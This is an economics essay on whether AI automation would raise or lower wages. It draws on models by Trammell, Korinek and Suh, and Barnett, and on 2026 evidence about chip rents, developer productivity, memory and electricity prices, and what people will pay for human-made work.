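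Chip rents are another clue to which kind of transition is under way. In a compute-binding transition, the value of a unit of compute falls steadily as the stock grows, whereas in an algorithm-binding one it can jump, because each new ability lets existing chips do more valuable work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, yet rents rose in 2026, which fits the algorithm-binding case better. But the most recent reports conflict. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips in late November, while two price indexes quoted by Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, showed rents for Nvidia's newer B200 chip rising by 20% and 40% over the three months to early December. Rents also depend on export rules and on how many chips manufacturers can deliver, so a few months of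 prices cannot settle the question.

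## When would full automation raise wages, and when would it lower them?

Pickers in the orchard earned the most when AI could plan but not yet pick. Partial automation (case A) often works this way. While an essential step still needs people, extra machines give each person more to work with, and their time becomes more valuable. Economists call two inputs gross complements if piling up one alone soon stops raising output, and gross substitutes if output can keep growing that way. Inputs are gross complements when their elasticity of substitution is below 1. For capital and labour, most estimates are well below 1, according to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*

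### Where people are still the bottleneck

Some of the best evidence comes from software development, because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that autocomplete code raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, because people still had to review the code and launch the product.

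The 180% and 30% figures cover different sets of tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the economists did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. But the gains also shrink from stage to stage when the tool is the same. Agents that work alongside developers raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%.

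Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. Suppose an app depends equally on code and review, with that elasticity between them:

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose software output depends on the amount of code, C, and the hours of human review, H, both of which start at 1. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%, but it would make an extra hour of review about two and a half times as valuable. Automating one stage can therefore raise pay at another. Whether it has done so in software is less clear, because reviewers gain little from extra code if nobody wants the products. More new apps have appeared in most of the big app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased.

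AI is also getting better at finishing whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for its successor in November 2026. But freelance projects are more self-contained than most employees' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

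In the United States, pay is rising while labour's share of income falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share in businesses outside farming at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose 2.4% and hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure and reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. These statistics do not separate the effects of AI from other causes.

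A falling labour share can be a sign that automation is raising wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* analyses a competitive economy with constant returns to scale and finds that wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, automation lowers it and raises wages. The paper estimates that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all above it, so more automation should raise wages there. This prediction applies to the next steps in automation and does not cover the last one, after which no task needs people.

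### Returns to scale and substitution

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) asks what happens once machines can make everything people consume more cheaply than people can. He assumes that society then builds a great many of these machines. In almost any model, output is then much higher and labour's share of it much lower, so wages could rise or fall.

In his simplest models, the result depends on returns to scale and on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or still complement them a little. Returns to scale are constant if doubling labour and capital together doubles output, decreasing if it less than doubles output, and increasing if it more than doubles output. In the table, K is capital, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive each unit of capital and labour is.

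| Returns to scale | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall: Y = √(AK + BL) |
| Constant | Wages rise: Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))² | Wages could rise or fall: Y = AK + BL |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise: Y = (AK + BL)² |

The results differ widely in an example where B and L are both 1 and AK grows from 100 to 10,000. With constant returns and imperfect substitutes, the wage rises from 11 to 101, even though the labour share falls from 9% to 1%. With constant returns and perfect substitutes, the wage stays at 1. With increasing returns and perfect substitutes, it rises from 202 to about 20,000. With decreasing returns and perfect substitutes, it falls from 0.05 to 0.005, because each extra robot reduces how much another worker, human or robot, adds to output.

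In the remaining case, decreasing returns with imperfect substitutes, wages rise with capital only if the help people get from machines outweighs crowding. If the function for constant returns and imperfect substitutes is changed so that doubling all inputs multiplies output by less than 2, wages still rise with capital when the multiple is above about 1.41 and fall when it is below.

Full automation reliably lowers wages only when machines are perfect substitutes for workers and production has decreasing returns to scale. Returns decrease when something production needs, such as land, cannot grow along with everything else. Trammell considers this effect weak under conditions close to today's, because natural resources receive a small share of income.

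He thinks many people without a background in economics assume decreasing returns without noticing. They ask why anyone would pay a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. This reasoning is sound for a single industry. If cheap robots start cutting hair, the price of haircuts drops and barbers earn less. But if robots enter every industry and returns are constant, a kilowatt-hour can produce a lot of valuable goods, so its price rises. Power plant owners get rich, but that alone doesn't make barbers poorer.

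### How much equipment each worker gets

With constant returns and perfect substitutes, wages equal B, and theory alone does not determine how large B is. Restrepo's cap on wages, the value of the compute that could replace a person, is one example of B. Trammell shows that B need not be what people could produce without any capital, because robots do not replace all of the equipment that people use.

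In Trammell's example, capital can take the form of equipment or of robots that use equipment just as people do. Suppose half of income goes to the owners of equipment, each worker has 4 units of it, and the wage is half the square root of that amount, which is 1. Then someone invents a robot that does everything a person does. If a robot takes as much capital to build as 4 units of equipment, wages stay at 1. Robots add to the workforce, but investment keeps pace, so every worker still has 4 units. Trammell compares this to a rise in population that leaves capital per person unchanged.

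If a robot takes as much capital to build as 16 units of equipment, investors add equipment until each worker has 16 units before they build any robots, and the wage rises to 2. If a robot takes only as much as 1 unit, they shift capital from equipment into robots until each worker, human or robot, has 1 unit, and the wage falls to 0.5. So even with constant returns to scale, wages can fall if robots are cheap and can rise if they are expensive.

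The effect can also differ between workers. If machines still complement one skill a little but perfectly replace all others, pay for that skill rises as the number of machines grows, while pay for the others does not. If few people have that skill, full automation might lower almost everyone's wages.

### When capital leaves the tools people use

Even constant returns and imperfect substitution do not always protect wages. The table assumes that all capital is alike, but a robot factory that runs itself does nothing for a carpenter, while a better saw does. Trammell captures the difference in a model with two sectors:

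Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^a (BL)^(1−a)

A fraction z of capital goes into tools for people, and the rest goes into machines that produce without people. Each unit of capital in this autonomous sector yields A. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the human sector's income that goes to the owners of tools.

Investors move capital between the sectors until one more unit earns the same in both. This means that tools must also earn A:

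a(zK)^(a−1) (BL)^(1−a) = A

Rearranging gives the amount of tools per person:

zK/L = B(a/A)^(1/(1−a))

The wage is the extra output from one more person working with these tools:

w = (1 − a)B(a/A)^(a/(1−a))

If a is one half and B is 1, raising A from 1 to 10 cuts the wage from 0.25 to 0.025 and tools per person from 0.25 to 0.0025. With plenty of capital, total output rises almost tenfold. Extra saving does not raise the wage. K does not appear in the wage formula because, once the autonomous sector is running, every extra unit of capital goes there.

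Growth in B, the productivity of human labour, can offset the fall. For wages to hold steady, B must grow a/(1 − a) times as fast as A. That is half as fast if a is one third, equally fast if a is one half, and twice as fast if a is two thirds. Trammell puts the required rate between zero and the growth rate of A, which is correct only if a is below one half. If the human sector divided its income as American businesses do today, with 52.7% going to labour, B would have to grow about nine-tenths as fast as A.

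The condition is easier to picture in terms of the tools themselves. Suppose B stays at 1 and tools improve instead, so that each unit of them does the work of C units. The wage becomes:

w = (1 − a)(aC/A)^(a/(1−a))

C and A affect wages only through their ratio. Wages hold steady if tools for people improve as fast as autonomous machines, and fall if tools improve more slowly. When a is one half, wages halve about every nine years if tools improve by 2% a year and machines by 10%, which are rates like those in the debate about horses.

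### Priced out of capital markets

Some people make the same argument in terms of borrowing. Suppose a lathe costs $10,000 and adds $30,000 a year to what a machinist can produce. If investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere, the machinist can rent the lathe for about $500 a year, ignoring wear. If autonomous machines earn 500% a year, no investor will rent out a lathe for less than $50,000 a year, which is more than it adds to the machinist's output. Building more lathes does not solve the problem, because the same money would earn more in autonomous machines. The machinist has to work by hand, and might not earn enough for food and housing.

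This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that autonomous machines keep earning such high returns even as people build more of them. If returns fall as the easy uses run out, investors will eventually turn back to lathes. The second is that lathes stay expensive. If AI cuts the price of a lathe to $1,000, the machinist can rent it for $5,000 a year and keep $25,000, even if investors demand a 500% return. AI might well make tools much cheaper, but the same advances would probably also cut the cost of autonomous machines and raise their returns further. Comparing C with A in the two-sector model is one way to judge which effect is larger.

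Moving to a no-AI zone would help a machinist who already owned land and tools. Anyone else would still have to rent them at prices set by the AI economy.

A shortage of capital could also hurt workers temporarily, even without a permanent difference between the two sectors. Barnett argues that AI workers could multiply faster than factories, machines and infrastructure, which would leave each worker with less to work with. In a comment on Trammell's post, Barnett says they have identified almost the same conditions for falling wages. Trammell replies that he might be more pessimistic, because Barnett's argument centres on decreasing returns, and wages could also fall if capital moved away from human tools.

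### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as automation goes from partial to full. They treat work as many small tasks that differ in complexity, and suggest measuring complexity by the computation a machine needs to do the task. Machines or people can do the simpler tasks, but only people can do the more complex ones. As technology advances, machines become able to do increasingly complex tasks.

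Each advance in automation lets firms use plentiful capital in place of scarce labour, which raises output and pushes wages up, but it also crowds people into fewer remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. The table applies their equations to an economy with four units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, where one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one person.

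| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.73 | 1.68 | 97% |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 55% of tasks. As that share rises from 60% to 80%, output grows by a quarter while the wage falls by 61%. The wage stops falling well before full automation, when the share of automatable tasks equals capital's share of all capital and labour, which is 80% here. Beyond that point, there aren't enough tasks that only people can do to employ everyone, so some people do work that machines could also do, and everyone earns only as much as a unit of capital.

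More capital delays the fall in wages but can make it steeper. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are harder to substitute for each other, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks. Wages then drop by about 85% before automation reaches 91%.

Capital therefore has to grow fast enough to keep labour scarce, and Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there are always some tasks that machines can't do, wages can keep rising. With the values they use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse and do not recover.

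On the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects that the best AI agent could not complete to a professional standard fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in thirteen months, much faster than 18% a year. But the index covers only remote freelance work and measures what AI can do, not what firms have adopted. The model's tasks are also far smaller than a freelance project, so an agent might fail at a whole project because it cannot do one task.

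Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In business as usual, the share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow almost as fast.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while economic growth eventually reaches 18% a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
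- In the last scenario, AI automates a large fraction of tasks quickly, but a long tail of tasks remains beyond it. Wages collapse, then start rising again around year nine, when capital has grown enough to make people scarce once more.

The fourth scenario shows that a sudden fall in wages might be temporary. In the two AGI scenarios, however, no amount of saving can prevent wages from collapsing. If capital could adjust instantly, wages would keep rising until the last task was automated, and then drop all at once to the same low level.

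Korinek gives a similar outline in a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*. He expects that automation will probably raise wages until it crosses some threshold, and that wages will then collapse suddenly.

### How far would wages fall?

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 to 0.50. The same fall would take somebody earning $30 an hour to a little under $11, still above the $7.80 an hour that matches the American poverty line, so a "collapse" in this model does not necessarily mean a wage below subsistence.

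Trammell objects that such estimates of where wages settle are arbitrary. By his account, Korinek and Suh choose a production function with two adjustable parameters, one for how easily capital replaces labour and one for the weight on each, and fit both to today's economy. They then raise the first parameter until capital can replace labour perfectly, and hold the second fixed. But they could just as well have held the difference between the two parameters fixed, which would have given a different wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed in conversation that they had no particular justification for their choice.

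The simulations of the four scenarios instead automate more tasks while keeping the ease of substitution between tasks constant. They have a similar weakness, because the size of the fall depends on the share of tasks that machines can already do at the start, which Korinek and Suh set at 61%. With the same labour share and elasticity, their equations would give a fall of about 42% if the starting share were 50%, and about 91% if it were 80%. Economists cannot look up the right share because the tasks are much smaller than anything in official descriptions of jobs.

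The more robust result is that full automation ends the premium people earn while only they can do the remaining work. Their wage is then B in Trammell's formula for constant returns and perfect substitutes. That wage could be far below today's, or above it if people still have good equipment to work with.

Wages could also start growing again after a collapse. When Korinek and Suh's model lets AI automate research as well as production, new technology raises the returns to everything, including labour. They also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but that the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

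Adding a resource in fixed supply worsens the outlook for wages in every scenario. In the business-as-usual scenario, wages no longer rise forever. If the fixed resource receives just 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after about 25 years people earn no more than the capital that could replace them, even though some tasks still need a human.

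## Could scarce land and energy price people out of food and housing?

A resource in fixed supply lowered wages in all of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. Barnett bases his argument that wages could fall below subsistence on the same problem. Investors can add AI workers and machines almost without limit, but they cannot add land, so each worker eventually has less land to work with.

### Adding land to the equation

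Barnett's article for Epoch AI starts from a standard production function and adds land to it:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI together) and K is capital. W is land, or any other essential input that investment cannot increase. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market they are also the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land. The wage, which equals the marginal product of labour, is:

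w = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c

Investors can copy workers and machines, but not land. Doubling workers (L) and machines (K) while land (W) stays fixed multiplies the wage by 2^(−c), which is always less than 1. If land doubled too, output would double and wages would stay the same.

A machine that does everything a worker does, and needs nobody to run it, affects wages in the same way as another worker, so AI does not belong in K under full automation. More machinery raised wages throughout the industrial era because machines such as power looms needed operators, and extra looms made those operators more valuable. The same reasoning holds for AI under partial automation (case A), where it does belong in K.

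### How long could innovation stay ahead?

Better technology raises A, which can offset the crowding. Barnett thinks this could continue for many years after companies deploy AGI widely, because a larger population of AIs also produces more inventions. The improvement needed is modest if land receives a small share of income. Suppose labour and capital both grow by 18% a year, the long-run rate for capital in Korinek and Suh's simulations. To keep wages steady, technology would have to improve by only 0.8% a year if land receives 5% of income, but by about 5% a year if land receives 30%.

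Barnett does not expect innovation to continue forever. Growth of even 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The comparison is loose, because productivity measures value, and a film can become more valuable without using more atoms. But workers have to buy food with their wages, and there is a physical limit to how much food an acre can produce. Once innovation slows, adding workers and machines lowers wages, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

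Wages would stop falling only when they reached the cost of running an AI, because companies would keep adding AI workers as long as each one brought in more than it cost to run. In the long run, that cost would be mostly energy. Barnett expects AI to get more work out of a unit of energy than people do, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, because people get tired, forget things and lose concentration. Wages could then settle below the price of a person's food.

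Barnett's estimate of the chance that wages fall below subsistence rises from 1 in 3 within 20 years to 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are personal guesses rather than the output of a model. They allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. The 20-year figure depends less on land than the 100-year one, because he expects factories and infrastructure to be the main short-term bottleneck.

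### How far would crowding push wages down?

Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and technology stops improving. The wage would have to fall 33-fold to reach the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. The table shows how many times labour and capital would have to double to cause that fall. In the first two rows, land's share of income stays constant. In the last two, land is harder to replace with labour and capital, so its share rises as land becomes relatively scarce.

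| Land's share of income | Wage cut from the first doubling | Doublings needed to reach $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 3.4% | 101 |
| Always 30% | 19% | 17 |
| Starts at 5%, elasticity of substitution 0.8 | 4.6% | 18 |
| Starts at 5%, elasticity of substitution 0.5 | 9.3% | 7 |

The 101 doublings in the first row could never happen on Earth. If each machine did the work of one person, there would be so many workers that each one's share of the planet's mass would weigh less than a bacterium. So if land's share stays at 5%, crowding alone is not a realistic threat to wages.

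The last row is much more worrying, even though land's share also starts at 5%. By the time the wage reaches $3, land receives about 84% of all income. With labour and capital growing by 18% a year, this would take less than 30 years, compared with more than 400 years in the first row.

The table measures wages in goods in general, but people near subsistence spend most of their money on food and housing, which use more land than most goods do. In Barnett's equation, the amount of a good that a wage can buy falls at a rate set by land's share of that good's cost. If land makes up 20% of the cost of food, each doubling cuts the food a worker can afford by 13%, and a 33-fold fall takes about 25 doublings, even if land's share of the whole economy is only 5%.

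### Would land's share stay small?

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, find that the combined income from fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture has made up less than 5% of world income since 1970, with no clear trend, and was about 3% in 2019. Over the same period the world's population doubled, and both labour and capital grew faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. If natural resources were hard to replace, their growing scarcity should have raised their share of income.

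Eden and Kuruc therefore estimate the elasticity of substitution at about 1, the value that keeps the share constant. They also calculate that halving natural resources relative to labour and capital would raise the share from 3% to 30% only if the elasticity were about 0.21 or lower.

A world crowded with AI workers is far outside this evidence. Eden and Kuruc study human populations of roughly today's size and say they have "little confidence in statements about what happens at much larger population sizes". They also cite research by Hassler and colleagues, who found that even if a resource is hard to replace in the short run, its share can stay flat in the long run as long as inventors keep finding ways to use less of it. In Barnett's long run, inventors have run out of such ideas, so the low short-run elasticity, which makes wages fall quickly, might be the better guide.

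Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, also puts the share of natural resources at about 5%. He thinks it may stay low for a long time, but expects it to approach 100% eventually if technology matures and people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. He notes that the share is already much higher if it includes urban land, which Eden and Kuruc leave out.

Urban land is expensive mainly because it is close to other people. Trammell points out that the $411,000 price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. House buyers mostly pay for the building or the location. If robots made building cheaper and people no longer had to live near a job, housing could become more affordable even as wages fell, until more profitable uses for land like that pasture drove up its price.

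### Half an acre of sunlight

The world has roughly half an acre (2,000 square metres) of cropland per person, which receives about 400 kilowatts of sunlight averaged over day and night. The food a person eats supplies about 100 watts, or one part in 4,000 of that sunlight. A solar farm on the same land would generate about 20 kilowatts, 200 times the power supplied by the food.

An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so the half-acre could run 14 of them. On Restrepo's estimates of the brain's computing power, 14 H100s are equivalent to somewhere between a seventieth of a brain and 1.4 brains. They can also run all year, whereas a person works for about 2,000 hours. Altogether, if AI needed as much computation as a brain, the land could power between 0.06 and 6 times as much work as the person it feeds can do. If AI became 100 times as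 energy-efficient, the range would be 6 to 600 times. (These figures leave out the energy needed to make the chips and to run robots.)

Solar farms are not about to replace wheat, because the scarce things at the moment are panels, power lines and chips, rather than land. An acre of panels generates about 350 megawatt-hours a year, which would sell for more than $10,000 at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, yet an acre of Montana pasture costs only about $920 to buy. The AI chips that existed in early 2026, equivalent to 15 million H100s, could run on about 2,100 square kilometres of solar farms, an area smaller than Luxembourg.

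The world's cropland covers about 7,600 times the area of the solar farms needed to power current computing capacity. If that capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, the solar farms would need as much land as all that cropland after seven and a half years. But even at $10,000 each, that many chips would cost about ten times the world's annual output. Growth on this scale would need an economy that had already automated most of its production.

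AI companies could also build in places where nobody farms. No company would pay more for a wheat field than the extra cost of building in a desert instead, including the cost of cables. Farm rents should therefore stay moderate while suitable deserts are available, unless data centres need the same water or grid connections as farms.

New technology could also reduce the amount of land people need. If factories could turn electricity into food without any losses, 10 square metres of solar farm would feed a person. The person would still have to earn enough to buy the electricity. A year's food contains about 880 kilowatt-hours, so someone working 2,000 hours a year would have to earn the price of 0.44 kilowatt-hours per hour. If energy were the only cost, an AI that could do the same job on less than 440 watts could undercut them. Matching a brain with today's chips takes between 14 kilowatts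 and 1.4 megawatts, so AI would have to become about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient to do this.

### Phones and electricity in 2026

AI companies already compete with households for memory chips. According to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), the market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027. It also expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones for less than $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

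The shortage is hitting poorer buyers hardest. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) reported in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that memory costs had more than quadrupled in a year. They forecast that Android phone shipments would fall by 24.3% in 2026 and iPhone shipments by only 1.3%. Part of the rise in the average price comes from manufacturers dropping their cheapest models. Removing the 173 million phones that sold for less than $100 in 2025 would have raised that year's average price by about 13%, even if no individual phone had cost more. The rise in the average therefore overstates how much the prices of individual phones increased, but the loss of the cheapest models still hurts people who could afford nothing else.

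Memory differs from land because manufacturers can make more of it, and IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028.

Electricity prices are harder to interpret. PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid from New Jersey to northern Illinois, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. In *Data centers and your electric bills*, Sherman (2026) reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt a day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. For a household that adds 2 kilowatts to peak demand, that raises the yearly cost from about $21 to $240. Sherman, who writes for an Illinois consumer group, blames data centres for much of the increase. In *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, Howland (2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor links them to nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions.

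But these charges are only one part of the cost of electricity. Howland (2026) reports in a later article, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*, that PJM's total wholesale costs rose by 46% to $56.7 billion in the year to date. If the 9% covers everything that data centres added, they account for less than a third of the increase, even if they added nothing the year before. In *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, Tuvel (2026) spent a year studying the question for New Jersey, which belongs to PJM, and answers "mostly not yet".

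The evidence is therefore stronger for phones than for household electricity. In both markets, AI companies can raise the prices households pay without replacing any workers, so a person's living costs can rise while their wage stays the same.

### Why owners gain when tenants lose

In Barnett's equation, the rent on an acre rises in proportion to total output. If land receives 30% of income, 17 doublings of labour and capital cut a wage of $100 a day to about $2.90 and raise the rent on every plot about 3,800-fold. A worker who owned a plot that used to rent for $1 a day would lose about $97 a day in wages but gain about $3,800 a day in rent, while a worker who rented that plot could no longer afford it.

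Both changes happen because more workers and machines compete to use each acre, which makes an additional worker less valuable and an additional acre more valuable. Total income rises enormously, so nobody would have to go hungry if landowners or a government shared the rent. But the equation does not determine who owns the land, and markets alone would give the tenant none of the rent.

Most households are somewhere between these two workers. They gain from higher land prices only if they own more land than they use, and the land they use includes the fields that grow their food. A family that owns its house in a town pays no rent for it, but still buys food at prices that reflect the rent on farmland. It could sell or rent out the house if somebody wanted the site, but an AI company would have no reason to buy the land under many ordinary houses.

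A country with plenty of land and minerals can have the same problem if foreigners own them. Trammell, drawing on the economist Thomas Piketty, notes that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. If those resources became more valuable, about half the gain would go abroad unless the government taxed it.

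## Would people still pay for work done by humans?

Customers sometimes care whether a person or a machine does the work, though most of the models so far assume they don't. Spectators pay to watch sprinters even though a motorbike is faster, and many mourners would want a human priest at a funeral. If customers spent enough on such work, people could keep earning wages even after machines could do everything else.

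### The relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls goods and services that customers value partly because a human provides them the "relational sector". He includes the work of nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and clergy as well as artists, and estimates that the main relational categories employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas gives the example of a doctor who leaves everything to machines except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them. The job counts as relational if patients will pay extra for that part.

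Imas expects the sector to grow as people get richer, just as services grew while farming shrank. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts to people wanting different things as they get richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

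These figures come from a world in which machines can't yet nurse or teach very well, so they don't measure how much patients would pay for a human nurse if a robot were just as good. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational, and need to ask people what they would pay for each service with and without a human in it.

### What people pay when AI is as good

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market in computer games with 1,025 Americans. Some participants, including 180 who worked in creative industries, designed games by instructing an AI coding agent. An AI also designed games on its own, from a single prompt and with no chance to test them. Players then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each game instead of a basic version, under rules that rewarded honest answers. In the first study, they offered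 an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. The creative professionals' games also earned less than the AI's.

Telling players who had designed a game made almost no difference. Across the studies, the AI's games led by 6.8 cents when players did not know the origin and by 6.0 cents when they did. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer did not help either. But this is a weak test of the taste for handmade things, because the human designers had also used an AI agent to make their games.

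Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. They told half the readers that an AI had written it and let the others believe it was by the author Jason Brown. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story lower, but both groups offered an average of about 18 cents from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, with a difference of 0.2 cents between them. Of all participants, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing, yet even among them the label made no significant difference to the offers. This is a reason to discount surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

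Other experiments did find a premium. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) report that listeners liked AI-generated songs better than human ones, but would pay less for them after learning that an AI had made them. Pop listeners accounted for most of the effect. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, the AI label did not lower ratings.

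Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. People bid 44% more for a human-made print when they believed it was the only copy, and 21% more for an AI-generated one. (In the interview, Imas instead says that the number of copies made "no difference" for AI prints.) The 44% is a premium for owning the only copy, so it does not measure how much more people pay for a human artist. Imas told Patel that people also valued a unique print much more if a person had made it, but he did not say how much more. If customers are paying for exclusivity, an artist who sells more copies gets less for each one. This affects nurses and tutors less, because they usually give their attention to one person or a small group anyway.

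Customers can only pay extra for human work if they know which work is human. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median respondent got 60% right. People said their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents said this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern was similar when the favourite was AI-generated. Even among people with the most negative opinions of AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated favourite and believed a human had made it. Without reliable labels, sellers of AI art could collect some of the premium that buyers intend for human artists.

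### Could enough compute replace the human touch?

People may care more about who looks after their children than about who designed a game. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation in about 30% of occupations with today's AI, and in 58% if AI became better and cheaper than people. Much of the opposition therefore fades as AI improves. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) reports strong resistance in jobs tied to trust, care and human meaning. The remaining objections may be matters of principle, but unlike Abel and Johnson, Friis and Riley did not ask people to pay to uphold their principles.

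Restrepo doubts that even care work is safe from AI competition. He describes an AI that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, is always available and never gets tired. He asks whether anybody would still insist on a human, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical AI because it lacked the human touch. If patients were just as happy with the AI, the cost of its compute would cap what human therapists could earn, as it capped the potters' earnings in the orchard economy.

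Restrepo's argument is strongest where people mainly want a result, such as recovering from an illness, and weaker where the people doing the work are the attraction, as in a chess match. Trammell points out in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, that people spend more in total on watching humans play chess than computers, even though computers play far better.

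### Getting richer, or finding new things to buy

In the same essay, Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human work could in theory keep wages high as a share of income. Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person consumes, and L is the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide at most N in satisfaction, and human work can provide at most 1. If N is 10, people care far more about machine-made goods overall. But once they have plenty, another one adds almost nothing, and they would rather spend their money on human work, such as a concert.

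Trammell expects N to keep rising because inventors will find new things for machines to make. The table applies his equation to an economy where each person supplies one unit of work and people own all the machines and spend all their income.

| Machine-made goods per person | Share spent on human work if N stays at 10 | Share spent on human work if N grows as fast as K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
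| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

When N grows as fast as K, wages do not fall. A unit of human work buys one unit of machine-made goods in every row. But people have ten times as many of those goods by the last row, so wages become a small part of their income.

Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that singers would eventually receive nearly all income, because people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and spending on singers remained negligible. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of American GDP, and the sector's wages make up less than 0.6% of GDP. Those wages would have to grow more than 80-fold as a share of GDP to replace all the wages Americans earn today.

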